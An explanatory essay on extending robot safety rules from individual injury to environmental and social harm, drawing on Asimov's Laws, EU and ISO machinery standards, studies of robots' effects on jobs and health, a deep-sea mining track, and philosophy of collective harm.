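# Extending Robot Safety Rules to Long-Term Environmental and Social Harm

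## What do robot safety rules protect now?

Robot safety rules are requirements for how engineers build and program robots, meant to keep the machines from hurting people. The most famous are the fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which the American writer Isaac Asimov published in 1942. Real manufacturers must follow rules in technical standards and product law, which cover matters such as how a robot arm must stop when somebody opens the gate of its enclosure. Both the fictional and the real rules mainly protect individual people from injury.

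A machine can also do damage without injuring anyone. Heavy harvesting robots might compact the soil across a whole valley, or a town might lose the trade its people had arranged their lives around. Whether safety rules could cover such damage is an open question, and the answer depends largely on what the present rules do and why they work as well as they do.

Harm, in the broad sense, is a setback to an interest. Most safety documents define it more narrowly, and their definitions differ. An *injury rule* is a safety rule that counts only injury or damage to the health of individual people as harm. An *extended rule* would also cover harm to *collectives* (communities, cultures and ecosystems, treated as things that can themselves be harmed) or harm that takes years to appear.

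### Asimov's Three Laws

Asimov first set out all three Laws together in the short story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence, except where that conflicts with the first two. Philosophers call this kind of ordering lexical priority, which means that a higher rule always prevails over a lower one, however much is at stake under the lower one.

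The First Law bans a robot from injuring people, and its inaction clause requires the robot to step in when they would otherwise come to harm. The ban concerns only the robot's own actions, so a robot that stands still will normally satisfy it but may well break the inaction clause. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", people work for short spells amid radiation that is safe for them at low doses but destroys robots' brains. Robots keep rushing in to save people who are in no danger, and are destroyed. So the engineers build some robots with only the ban. This stops the needless rescues but creates a worse problem. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it can catch the weight in time, and then decide not to catch it.

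A rule against causing harm and a rule against allowing it differ more as the thing being protected gets larger. A robot that must not drain a marsh has to know the effects of its own work. If it also had to prevent harm to every marsh, it would have to drop whatever it was doing and start a job that never ends.

Asimov also broadened the meaning of harm. In "Liar!", a telepathic robot tells people comforting lies because it counts hurt feelings as harm. This harm still falls on individuals. Asimov later added a Zeroth Law, which protects humanity as a whole and takes priority over the original three. Robot constitutions, the written rules that developers give to language models that control robots, descend from Asimov's Laws.

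Asimov thought his laws of robotics only put into words what people expect of every tool, starting with safety. Engineers who write machine-safety standards also start there, but they ask the manufacturer to break "harm" down into steps rather than asking the machine to understand the word.

### From hazard to harm

Suppose a robot arm in a factory lifts iron castings from a conveyor onto a pallet. The moving arm and its load are a *hazard*, even when nobody is near. When a casting jams and a worker reaches in to free it, the worker is exposed to the hazard, which creates a *hazardous situation*. If the arm then starts up and breaks the worker's forearm, the fracture is the *harm*. *Risk* combines the probability of that harm with its severity.

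Some invented figures make the combination clearer. Suppose workers reach into the enclosure 200 times a year, and on one reach in 10,000 the arm starts up and breaks the worker's forearm. That is one broken forearm every fifty years for a single arm, but a manufacturer that has sold 500 such arms can expect ten a year. Adding a light curtain (a row of beams that cuts the power when a hand passes through) that fails one time in a hundred would reduce this to one a decade. Slowing the arm so that it causes bruises instead of fractures would make the injuries less severe but no less likely.

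The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, legally requires manufacturers to reason this way. They must determine the machine's limits, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, then identify the hazards, estimate the risks and decide whether those risks need reducing. To reduce a risk, they must first try to design the hazard out, then add guards or other protective devices, and finally warn users about any risk that remains. For the casting arm, that means trying to move the place where castings jam beyond the arm's reach before considering light curtains or warning signs.

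The procedure is designed to protect people from physical harm. A "danger zone" is a space in or around the machine where a person's health or safety is at risk, and an "exposed person" is anyone wholly or partly inside it. Manufacturers are responsible for the dangers their own machine creates, but they do not have to build a robot arm that catches a worker falling off a ladder across the hall. In Asimov's terms, the engineers adopted the ban on injuring people but not the general duty to rescue them.

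### Four definitions of scope

The broadest definition of harm is in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for committees that draft safety standards. Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, gives the definition from the guide's 1999 edition, which covers physical injury to people, damage to their health, and "damage to property or the environment". Under this definition, polluting a stream is harm even if nobody drinks from it.

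This broad scope is optional, though. According to scope notes published by BSI, the British national standards body, the guide can apply to people only, to people and property, or to people, property and the environment. The notes also allow for long-term health consequences, so a harm is not excluded just because it appears much later.

For machinery, the standards committees chose a narrow definition of harm. ISO 12100, the general standard on assessing the risks of machines, limits harm to injury and damage to health, and the standards for particular kinds of machine build on it. If the casting arm leaks oil into a drain and nobody falls ill, the leak counts as environmental harm under Guide 51 but not as harm under ISO 12100.

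The British standard BS 8611, by contrast, deals specifically with robots and covers "ethical harm". It first appeared in 2016. In its description of the current edition, *BS 8611:2023* (2023), the standards body BSI explains that ethical hazards are broader than physical ones and include psychological and social hazards. BSI's earlier proposal for that revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, also listed environmental hazards. Of the four documents, BS 8611 comes closest to an extended rule, since a social hazard need not injure anybody.

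But BS 8611 is guidance for designers, managers and operators, and BSI leaves "safety elements" to the ordinary safety standards. BSI also warned in the proposal that the suggested remedies may not suffice in every scenario. The guidance gives designers a list of things to think about and some advice on each, but it doesn't set limits that a machine may not exceed.

The Machinery Regulation is the only one of the four that is itself law. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. The same rules will apply in Northern Ireland, and a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly gives the same date. The regulation covers most powered machines with moving parts, including industrial robots, but exempts products such as weapons and machines for military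 or police use.

The opening article of the European Union's rules sets out three grades of protection. It protects the health and safety of persons in all cases, domestic animals and property "where appropriate", and the environment "where applicable". Farm animals count as domestic animals, but wild animals are not listed. The annex that contains the design requirements is narrower still. It defines a hazard as a potential source of "injury or damage to health", and risk as the combination of how likely and how serious that injury or damage is.

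The legislators widened the idea of injury, though the rules still protect the health of individual people. Manufacturers must reduce the discomfort, fatigue and psychological stress that an operator faces, and should avoid letting the machine set the pace of work. Where people and machines share a space, the design must take account of the stress that working with the machine may cause. A robot that frightens the person beside it can therefore fall short of the requirements without touching anyone.

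### Which machines owe anything to the environment?

The European Union clarifies "where applicable" in the general principles of Annex III, which limit the environmental protection requirements to the machines in section 2.4. These are machines "specifically intended" for applying plant protection products, such as pesticides and weedkillers. The annex sets no environmental requirements for any other machine, robotic or not.

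Sprayer manufacturers must assess the risk that the chemical reaches the environment unintentionally. They must design the machine to put the chemical on the target area, minimize losses elsewhere and prevent drift. Filling the tank must not contaminate the water source. The operator must be able to stop spraying immediately, and no chemical may escape while spraying is stopped. Manufacturers must also test each type of machine for its application rate and how it distributes the chemical.

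The resulting boundary is rather odd. A field robot that kills weeds with a chemical must meet all of these requirements, but Annex III sets no environmental requirement for one that pulls up the same weeds with steel fingers, even if its wheels ruin the soil or it runs over birds' nests. Other laws, such as those on nature conservation, may well cover such a machine, but they apply outside the process by which a manufacturer shows that a robot is safe.

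Machines whose safety depends on artificial intelligence were due to come directly under the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. An amendment in July 2026 removed them from that regime. The European Commission must instead add "health and safety requirements" for AI to Annex III, to apply by 2 August 2028.

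These additions must reflect the AI Act's requirements and give a consistent level of protection, so they may bring in some concern for rights, though under the heading of health and safety. EUROGIP points out that their real effect depends on what the Commission writes. Elsewhere, the amendment refers to "complex and large societal harms" in a passage about very large online platforms and search engines.

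Critics of the change have also focused mostly on injury. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake doesn't engage and the driver has to stop the truck. Its complaint, a serious one, is that until 2028 no AI-specific law will require makers of such machinery to test these systems properly or make their failures traceable.

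### What makes an injury rule workable

This narrowness may not be an oversight, because injuries have four features that make it fairly easy to write rules against them. No standard lists these features, but each can be seen in the Machinery Regulation.

An injury has an identifiable victim, someone who was in the danger zone and can report the accident, see a doctor and claim compensation. When the European Commission decides which categories of machine need stricter checks, EU law requires it to consider the severity of the harm "which a person would suffer" and the number of persons that the harm might affect. Under these criteria, harm to a town counts only as harm to the individual people who live there.

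The *delay is short*. A worker struck by a robot arm can be in hospital within the hour. The Commission's evidence for the same decision includes accidents, near misses and data on damage to health over at least the preceding four years. That is ample for injuries like broken bones, but the Commission could learn little from it about a new machine whose effects take fifteen years to show.

An injury also has a traceable cause, and the law requires records that help trace it. Software that performs a safety function in a self-learning machine must allow its safety decisions to be recorded, and those records are kept for one year. A log of interventions and safety-software versions is kept for five years. Manufacturers must consider how machines affect one another, but the general duty covers only assemblies, meaning machines arranged to work together as a single whole. Two hundred robots that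 belong to forty owners and share only the river they take water from would not count as an assembly.

Finally, the rules use an *agreed measure*. Where a machine has no fixed workstation, the manufacturer measures its noise one metre from its surface and 1.6 metres above the floor. For a hand-held tool, the manufacturer measures vibration as an acceleration in metres per second squared. Devices that lift people need special assessment if the possible drop is more than three metres. Two competent inspectors measuring the same machine should get about the same number, even if people disagree about where to set the limits.

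Injury rules also cover noise and vibration, even though these can take years of work to cause harm. The rules rely on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a harm that nobody can measure directly or in time. Inspectors measure vibration now because medical research links it to later hand damage. It seems that an injury rule can work without one of the four features, in this case a short delay, if something else makes up for it.

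The wider harms usually lack more than one of these. The table gives a rough assessment of each, including *accumulative harm*, which many acts cause together even though each does little or no harm alone. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and exceptions are easy to find.

| Kind of harm | Identifiable victim | Short delay | Traceable cause | Agreed measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a community | Members, yes; the community itself, disputed | Sometimes | Seldom | No |
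| To a culture | Disputed | No | Seldom | No |
| To an ecosystem | A place on the map, with blurred edges | Sometimes | Sometimes, as with a spill | For parts of it |
| Accumulative | Often | Varies | No | Often |
| Delayed by years | Perhaps not yet born | No | Less and less as records lapse | Only through a proxy |

Harm to a culture is the hardest case by this measure. A language may lose its speakers over two or three generations, for reasons that include schools, wages, migration and television, and people who care about it disagree over whether it has died or changed. Accumulative harm is nearly the opposite. If exhaust from ten thousand delivery machines gives people asthma, the patients can be identified and the pollution can be measured, but nobody can tell which machine is responsible.

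The rules for sprayers are some evidence about which of the missing features matters most. They protect the environment without identifying a victim. The manufacturer does not have to show that a particular hedge or pond was worse off, or define the baseline for that comparison. The other three features are present, because the chemical leaves a particular nozzle immediately and a test can show how much lands off target. Drift serves as a proxy for whatever the chemical might later do to the hedge. A machine-safety rule can therefore apparently work without an identified victim, provided that there is something to measure at the machine and a reason to think that it matters further away. Soil compaction might meet these conditions, since wheel pressure is easy to measure. It is much less clear what an inspector standing beside the robot would measure for a language that is falling out of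 use or a town that loses its trade.

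## What harm do machines cause that injury rules do not count?

Several teams of economists have studied something close to the case of the town that loses its trade. They found lost jobs, lower wages and more deaths from drugs and alcohol in American communities after nearby industries bought robots, even as workplace injuries became rarer. Marine scientists have similarly studied what happened to a patch of the Pacific seabed after a mining machine spent four days there in 1979. An injury rule would count almost none of this damage, although it is easier to show that the machine damaged the seabed than that robots damaged the communities.

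### Robots and local jobs

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated how industrial robots affected US employment and wages between 1990 and 2007. Industrial robots are programmable machines that weld, paint, assemble or carry things without a human operator. American employers added about one robot per thousand workers from 1993 to 2007, and car makers use more of them than any other industry. The study compared 722 commuting zones, areas that approximate local labour markets and together cover the US mainland.

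They couldn't count the robots in each zone, because the robot makers' trade body publishes figures only by country and industry. They estimated each zone's *exposure to robots* from the industries its people worked in. For each of 19 industries, they took the share of the zone's workers employed in it before the robots arrived and multiplied that by the number of robots the industry had since added per thousand workers. The sum of the 19 results is the zone's exposure.

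Suppose car makers added ten robots per thousand workers and other industries added almost none (the figures are invented). A zone with a fifth of its workers in car plants would have an exposure of about two robots per thousand workers, while a zone with textile mills and no car plants would have an exposure close to zero. The real calculation also subtracts the robots an industry would have added by growing, so that a boom in car sales isn't counted as an advance in robotics.

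High-exposure zones might still have lost jobs for some other reason. A recession in Detroit, for example, would put car workers out of work and also change how many robots the car plants bought. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in five European countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics (Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden) to predict exposure in American zones. They based their estimates only on the predicted part of that exposure. A recession in Detroit doesn't make Swedish factories buy robots, so the predicted part should mostly reflect improvements in the technology.

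This method would fail if something other than robots hit the same industries in every rich country at once. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked the most likely alternatives, including Chinese imports, offshoring and investment in computers, and their results held. They also found that the zones most exposed to robots after 1990 had followed much the same path as other zones in the previous two decades, which makes it less likely that robots went to places already in decline.

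They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, compared with other zones. The fall in employment amounts to about six jobs per robot. Robots offset part of this loss elsewhere by making goods cheaper for people in other zones and raising profits that households across the country share. The national loss is therefore smaller, at about 3.3 jobs per robot, or 400,000 jobs in all. The national figure is less reliable than the local one because it depends on a model of trade between zones.

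The losses may also change over time. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their study period to 2014, the effect on employment was about 40% smaller and the effect on wages about 40% larger. They suggest that some of the jobs came back as wages continued to adjust.

Many of the people affected had never worked near a robot. In the economists' model, about two-thirds of the fall in local demand for labour came from businesses that serve local customers, such as builders, shops and personal services. For example, a hairdresser may have to close her salon because her customers at the car plant have lost their jobs. She is not an "exposed person" under the Machinery Regulation because she was never in the robot's danger zone, and guards or light curtains could not have prevented her loss.

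### Fewer injuries, more overdoses

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, studied both workplace injuries and wider health effects. They used a similar measure of exposure for 2005 to 2011 and took injury records from the federal workplace-safety agency, which collected them from about 80,000 workplaces a year. They report results for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, or 1.34 robots per thousand workers.

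An increase of that size led to about 1.2 fewer injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, a fall of 16% from the average. In manufacturing the fall was 28%. These are rates per worker, so a smaller workforce alone would not explain the fall. Robots probably took over heavy and dangerous tasks, since the share of people in very physical occupations also fell. However, Gihleb and colleagues found no significant change in injuries serious enough to keep people away from work, and their records came mainly from larger workplaces in hazardous industries.

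Over the same years, the same increase in exposure raised deaths from drug and alcohol abuse by 10.5%. It also raised the number of days a month when people described their mental health as "not good" by 14.9%, or about half a day. The actual growth in robots over the period was much smaller than one standard deviation and would account for increases of roughly 3% in these deaths and 4% in days of poor mental health.

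The percentages are safer to use than the death rates behind them. Gihleb and colleagues report an average of 390.6 drug- and alcohol-related deaths per 100,000 people, which looks far too high, since the American death rate from all causes was only about twice that. Their estimate for deaths therefore needs some caution, but another team found a similar pattern in an earlier period, which gives it some support.

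O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) studied automation from 1993 to 2007 in *Death by Robots?* and concluded that it raised deaths from all causes among men and women aged 45 to 54. They also linked it to more drug overdoses, suicides, homicides and deaths from heart disease, though the patterns varied by age and sex. Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect on suicide, but they studied different years and had suicide figures for only 542 counties, so they could have missed a modest effect.

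Robots were at most one cause of the American overdose crisis. *Causes of Excess Deaths in the US Compared With Other High-Income Countries* mentions automation and the loss of manufacturing jobs as suggested causes, but also the overprescription of opioids from the late 1990s and the spread of fentanyl since 2013. If doctors prescribed more opioids in factory towns, researchers could mistake the effect of the pills for that of robots. The comparison with Europe doesn't fully rule this out, because it still relies on towns with certain kinds of factory. However, Gihleb and colleagues allowed areas with more manufacturing to follow their own trend, and their results largely held.

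Separate evidence also indicates that losing work can lead to overdoses. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) compared American manufacturing counties where a car assembly plant closed with those where plants stayed open. After the closures, opioid deaths among working-age adults rose relative to the other counties. A plant closure is a much bigger shock than a new robot, so the study supports the proposed mechanism but can't show how much of the rise in deaths is due to robots.

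Some of the harm that injury rules leave out is ordinary harm to individuals, whether or not a community can also suffer societal harm of its own. An overdose death, for example, is damage to a person's health, so it may fit even the narrow definition of harm in the machinery standard ISO 12100. Manufacturers leave it out of their risk assessments because the robot contributes to the death only indirectly. An employer buys the robot and cuts jobs, local businesses lose customers, and someone who may never have seen the machine starts taking drugs, perhaps years later.

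### Why Germany looks different

German factories use more robots per worker than American ones, so the wider damage there may be worse. Gihleb and colleagues tested this by following 6,228 people in a long-running household survey from 1994 to 2016. They based each person's exposure to robots on their industry at the start, so that people who later changed jobs to avoid robots would not distort the result.

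Gihleb and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots was associated with a 5% fall in the risk of reporting a disability. People were also 4% less likely to be in very physical work. The study found no significant effect on job satisfaction, life satisfaction or the psychological demands of people's occupations.

To explain part of the difference, they cite Dauth and colleagues (2021), who found that robots did not cause disruptive job losses in Germany. New service jobs largely offset the manufacturing jobs that robots displaced. The shift happened mostly because young people started their careers in services, while existing factory workers tended to stay in work. Among manufacturing workers who retrained, those more exposed to robots had a lower risk of unemployment. In Sciencenews.dk's *Automation is harmful to the mental health of its human co-workers*,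 Rania Gihleb says the findings suggest that labour-market institutions affect how much robots damage mental health.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. The German analysis includes no figures for drug or alcohol deaths, so it can't show that robots left those unchanged. It also follows people who already worked in an industry in the 1990s, and would miss school-leavers who never got the factory jobs their older brothers had. Gihleb and colleagues mention an earlier study by Abeliansky and Beulmann (2019), which used similar German data and found that mental health declined as exposure to robots rose.

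Results from other countries differ too. According to the same literature review, Giuntella and Wang (2019) found sizable job and wage losses in China, while Graetz and Michaels (2018) found no significant effect on overall employment across 17 countries. It seems that industrial robots can damage the places around them, and that the amount of damage depends heavily on local conditions. If identical welding robots were installed in a Michigan town and a Bavarian one, and only one town suffered, an engineer could not explain the difference by inspecting the machines.

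### A mining track on the Pacific seabed

In March 1979 the Ocean Minerals Company lowered a mining machine from a ship to the floor of the Pacific, about 4,700 metres down, in the Clarion–Clipperton Zone, where potato-sized nodules rich in cobalt and nickel lie on the seabed. The machine was nine metres wide and moved on two Archimedes screws, which are rotating cylinders with a spiral blade. A rake between the screws picked up nodules, and a conveyor carried them to a crusher. Over four days the machine drove about 1.85 kilometres north and looped back south, disturbing roughly 0.4 square kilometres of seabed.

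Jones, Arias and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact and biological recovery in a deep-sea mining track*, describe the site 44 years later. In 2023 they used a remotely operated submersible to take photographs, sonar readings and samples of sediment and animals. They examined the strip that the rake had mined, the furrows that the screws had dug, and the ground beside the track where stirred-up sediment had probably settled. They compared these areas with an undisturbed site about two kilometres away and with photographs taken in the area in 1978, before the test.

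The furrows looked much as they had in 1979, and some were still 80 centimetres deep. Natural sediment settles there at no more than about 11 millimetres per thousand years. At that rate, filling a furrow half a metre deep would take over 40,000 years.

Some life had returned. Small animals living in the sediment were almost as numerous in the disturbed area as at the comparison site, and the quantity of microbes was similar. Xenophyophores, single-celled organisms that can grow to five centimetres across, had colonised even the most damaged parts of the track. Sea cucumbers and sea urchins were moving about in the track. Larger animals were more common where the sediment cloud had probably settled than at the undisturbed site.

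Larger animals had not recovered in the mined strip. Jones and colleagues counted fewer than 0.1 per square metre there, against 0.33 at the comparison site and 0.28 in the photographs from 1978. Animals that live fixed to one spot were almost absent. The screw furrows held 35 kinds of larger invertebrate from three major animal groups, while undisturbed ground held 76 kinds from nine.

The recovery may be less complete than these results suggest. The scientists could not always tell whether a sample of small animals came from the track or the ground just beside it, so they may have underestimated the damage. They also had only two measurements of microbes from inside the track and two from outside. In their study, "recovery" means that a particular measurement, such as the number of animals, has returned to its earlier level. They warn that the original ecosystem may never fully return once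 the nodules are gone.

The 1979 test is an imperfect guide to modern mining. The test machine's screws dug much deeper than the tracks on current machines, but it left many nodules behind and covered very little ground. A commercial operation might mine about 400 square kilometres a year for twenty years, each year disturbing about a thousand times the area of the test.

The machine was connected to the ship and people operated it remotely, so the case is not evidence about a robot's decisions. It is still relevant to robots because the machine's weight, screws and rake caused the physical damage, and it would have left the same track if a computer had steered it along the same route. The design was also the blueprint for most modern mining operations planned in the region.

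An injury rule also has little to apply to when nobody is near the machine. In this case, the ship's crew were nearly five kilometres above the seabed machine, so nobody was there to enter its danger zone. Under ISO 12100, neither the track nor a hedgehog killed by a robotic mower at night would count as harm, because no person was injured. The broader definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51 includes damage to the environment, so it would cover both.

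### Would a rule inside the machine have helped?

A machine can meet an injury rule and still cause wider harm. The seabed is the clearest example, because nobody was beside the machine to be injured. The evidence on factory robots is less direct, because none of the economists checked whether particular robots met a safety standard. But injuries fell overall as robots spread, which is the purpose of an injury rule, and local jobs and health still appear to have suffered.

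It's much harder to show that a rule inside the machine would have prevented the harm. The American studies compare places with more robots to places with fewer, not ordinary robots to robots that follow an extended rule, so they don't show what such a rule would do. A rule that worked only by slowing the spread of robots might have saved some jobs and lives in the surrounding towns, but on Gihleb and colleagues' figures it would also have left more workers injured.

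It is also unclear how a factory robot could follow the rule. It welds a car door the same way whether the company retrains or dismisses the workers the robot replaces. A programmer could make it stop whenever local unemployment passed some limit, but the company would probably buy a different robot or move the work elsewhere.

Public policy may have more influence on this kind of harm. Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien report in *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability* that more generous safety nets and greater social capital (the ties and trust between people in a community) appear to soften the effects of automation. This fits the German results, but places with generous benefits differ from others in many ways, so the benefits may not explain the whole effect.

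The case for a rule inside the machine is stronger on the seabed. At least once in 1979, nodules blocked the machinery and the operators raised the rake. The 2023 photographs show places where the mined strip stops abruptly and the nodules lie undisturbed, probably because the rake was up. Jones and colleagues found only two large sponges in the mined strip, both growing on nodules that the machine appeared to have passed over without disturbing. They conclude that reducing the collector's direct impact could limit the ecological damage from mining.

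Engineers could build some protections into a mining machine, for instance by limiting how deep it sinks or by making it leave strips of seabed untouched. But its purpose is to collect nodules, and some of the animals need those nodules to live on. A limit strict enough to protect all the animals would amount to a ban on mining the site. In international waters, the International Seabed Authority decides whether to allow mining, and it is still working out the rules for commercial mining.

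## Can a community or a culture be harmed, or only its members?

The job losses and overdose deaths in American factory towns happened to individual people. It is harder to say whether the towns themselves were also harmed. Some philosophers believe that a community or a culture can itself be a victim, while others treat such talk as shorthand for harm to its members. Anyone drafting an extended rule has to take a position on this, because the rule must specify whose losses count.

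### Harm as a setback to an interest

Much of this debate builds on the work of the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, he treats harm as the invasion of an interest. A person has an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose depending on what happens to it. In his 1984 book *Harm to Others*, he also requires the setback to that interest to be wrongful. If a better bakery opens across the street, the existing baker loses income, but the newcomer hasn't wronged him, so he is harmed only in the broad sense.

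Feinberg distinguishes welfare interests from ulterior interests. People have welfare interests in things they need whatever their goals, such as health and enough money, and some of these are good even for people who don't want them. They have ulterior interests in long-term goals, such as raising a family or advancing a cause, and these interests exist only because somebody has adopted the goal. A strong wish is not enough to create an interest. For example, few football fans who haven't bet on a match have a real stake in the result, however much they care about it.

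People can also have a stake in one another's well-being. Someone who maims a child also harms the child's loving parents, while a stranger who sees it happen may be very upset but is not harmed in Feinberg's sense. Members of families and other close groups may have "pooled interests", meaning that they succeed or fail together.

This account covers much communal loss without treating the community as a victim. Suppose a woman has run her town's brass band for thirty years, and it folds when the factory's workers move away. She has lost something she had a stake in, even if she never worked at the factory, but it doesn't follow that anyone wronged her. Feinberg notes that an earthquake can block people's interests but only human beings can invade them, so harm in the usual legal sense involves somebody's conduct. For a robot, that presumably means the conduct of its designer, owner or operator.

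### Smuha's three kinds of harm

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha uses Feinberg's definition but argues that individuals are not the only victims. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm, and illustrates all three with a facial-recognition system biased against people of colour.

If the system leads the police to discriminate against one man, he suffers *individual harm*. *Collective harm* is the sum of the harms to all the people of colour whom the system treats this way, even if they are strangers to each other. *Societal harm* is damage to an interest of society at large, beyond that sum. In this example, people of every colour have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, even if a camera never scans them.

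Smuha applies the same reasoning to democracy and the rule of law. Targeted manipulation of voters can distort an election for people who never saw the messages. Software that nobody can properly check may weaken the courts, which matters even to people who never go to court. She calls societal harm *sui generis* (of its own kind), citing the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought of society itself that way.

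Smuha's example shows that the harm extends beyond the people the system discriminates against, but not that it exceeds the losses of all individuals put together. Suppose the system wrongly stops 500 people in a city of one million. The other 999,500 residents now live in a less equal city, which Smuha would count as societal harm. But an individualist could count it as up to 999,500 further individual harms, most of them very small.

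To rule out this reading, Smuha would need a case in which society is worse off but no person is, now or later. None of her three examples fits that description. Unfair courts are bad for the people who might one day need them, and a rigged election is bad for the people the winner governs.

Group privacy is a harder case. Thomas and Bartolo (2022), in *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, cite interviews with African data experts about anonymized data. Such data can still reveal something about a whole community, and many African communities may regard sharing it as a violation of privacy. For example, a surveying drone might produce a map showing that one village has an unusually high rate of some disease. The map names nobody, so no villager can complain that it exposes their medical history.

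Even so, the villagers have something to lose. Employers might turn away anyone from that village, and its people may not want outsiders to know. They share an interest in keeping the secret, rather like one of Feinberg's pooled interests. It doesn't follow that the village has an interest in secrecy apart from theirs.

### The individualist reply

Some philosophers deny that a group can be harmed separately from its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* quotes Jan Narveson's claim that "only individuals can make decisions", hold values or reason. In his view, a group does not exist apart from the people in it. By the same reasoning, if a town declines, the people harmed are its residents, their relatives elsewhere and perhaps the children who will grow up there.

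A recent account of harm supports part of this conclusion by a different route. In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi argue that only beings with needs of their own can be harmed, including plants and other living things that feel nothing. A language presumably doesn't qualify, since it is not an organism. They also deny that offending people is enough to harm them, partly because it is easy to claim offence falsely. But they count damage to a person's ability to form a view of the good life as harm, so losing a culture might still harm its members if it damaged that ability.

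Groups also have uncertain boundaries. A fishing village belongs to a region and a nation, and it may contain two churches, several large families and a harbour association that don't get on. A rule protecting "the community" would have to specify which of these groups it covers.

The individualists seem right that somebody has to bear the loss, but this doesn't make injury rules adequate. If a million people each lose a little of something they value and nobody falls ill, nothing counts as harm under an injury rule. An individualist can explain whose losses these are and still agree that a safety rule should count them.

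### Goods that people can only have together

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued that some goods are "irreducibly social". The value of a shared language, for example, lies partly in the sharing. A joke or a greeting means something only if other people also know the customs behind it, so nobody could have that good alone. By contrast, people have to build a flood barrier together, but each household benefits separately from staying dry.

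Denise Réaume, a legal philosopher, makes a similar point about "participatory goods". These goods, such as friendship, a team game or a lively party, are good for each person only because others enjoy them too, whereas clean air is good for one person whether or not others breathe it. Réaume concludes that if anyone has a right to a participatory good, it must be the group. She mainly means a right against outsiders, who should not interfere with the good and perhaps should help sustain it. She doesn't think a linguistic minority may force reluctant people to speak its language.

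A good that no one can enjoy alone can still belong only to the people who enjoy it. When one of the last two speakers of a language dies, the survivor can no longer converse in it. That loss depends on there having been two speakers, but it doesn't make their community a third victim. Taylor's argument still matters for remedies, because a company can repay each worker's lost wages separately but can't restore a language by giving each villager a private share.

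Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, offered a way to protect shared goods without treating the group as a separate being. For Raz, a collective right exists when three conditions hold:

- The interests of human beings justify placing a duty on somebody else.
- Those interests are in a public good, which serves people as members of a group.
- No single member's interest would be enough to justify the duty.

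The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a city full of dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways would hardly oblige the city to build a network of them, but the combined interests of all its pedestrians might. The same could apply to delivery robots that crowd a town's pavements. Ten thousand residents who miss chatting outside the shops can perhaps expect the company to reroute its fleet, even though one such resident can't.

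Adina Preda doubts that this works as a theory of group rights. In *Group rights and shared interests*, she argues that interests can ground a genuine group right only if the group has an irreducible interest of its own. Otherwise, the members just have separate rights of the same kind. Haksar (1998), in *Collective rights and the value of groups*, thinks that some group rights don't reduce to individual rights but are still ultimately justified by the interests of individuals.

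This disagreement matters less for a safety rule than for a theory of rights. The delivery company's duty could be the same whether the residents share one right or thousands of them each hold a small claim. Either way, the rule would have to add up interests across people, whereas injury rules for machines define harm without doing so.

### Groups that can act

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent if it can form beliefs and goals, act on them and keep them reasonably consistent. The group's attitudes depend on those of its members but may differ from them.

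For example, suppose three people run a harbour and have agreed to hire a dredging robot if and only if the channel needs dredging and the robot is safe for the oyster beds. Ann believes both. Ben thinks the channel needs dredging but the robot is unsafe. Carla thinks the robot is safe but the channel is already deep enough. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so if the committee votes on the conditions and follows its rule, it will hire the robot even though Ben and Carla both oppose hiring it.

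A group of this kind can also have interests that differ from those of its members. A football club may benefit from dropping a player who badly wants to stay. A fishing co-operative might lose the business it has spent decades building, even if all its members find better jobs. If a collective can be harmed in ways that go beyond harm to its members, organised groups are probably the clearest examples.

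But many of the collectives that an extended rule would protect are not organised. Preda has argued elsewhere that a group needs a procedure for making decisions before it can hold rights, which excludes most ethnic and linguistic groups. Under this test, a mining company could be a victim, but not the language of the people living beside the mine.

Other philosophers think that a group can be harmed even if it can't act. Larry May and Paul Sheehy hold that a group's members can be so closely related that they have interests as a group. According to an earlier edition of the encyclopedia's entry, this means that whatever harms one member must harm them all. Miodrag Jovanović goes further and argues that national, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups can have value apart from what they do for their members. He excludes business corporations, so his list is nearly the reverse of one based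 on organisation.

Raz's approach looks like the safest basis for an extended rule because it requires the fewest assumptions. It lets a rule protect a shared good because people have a stake in it, without settling whether a village or a language has a stake of its own. It would not satisfy someone who thinks, like Jovanović, that a culture matters apart from its members. It also leaves open how to distinguish damage to a culture from changes its members have made.

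### When is cultural change harmful?

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka sees a culture as a context in which people choose how to live. It supplies their options, such as occupations, forms of family life and religious callings, and the language in which they understand those options. Tahzib's *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle* quotes a related claim by Raz that governments have a duty to give people an adequate range of valuable options, and that failing in this duty harms them. If Kymlicka is right about where options come from, destroying a culture can harm its members even if they keep their health and income.

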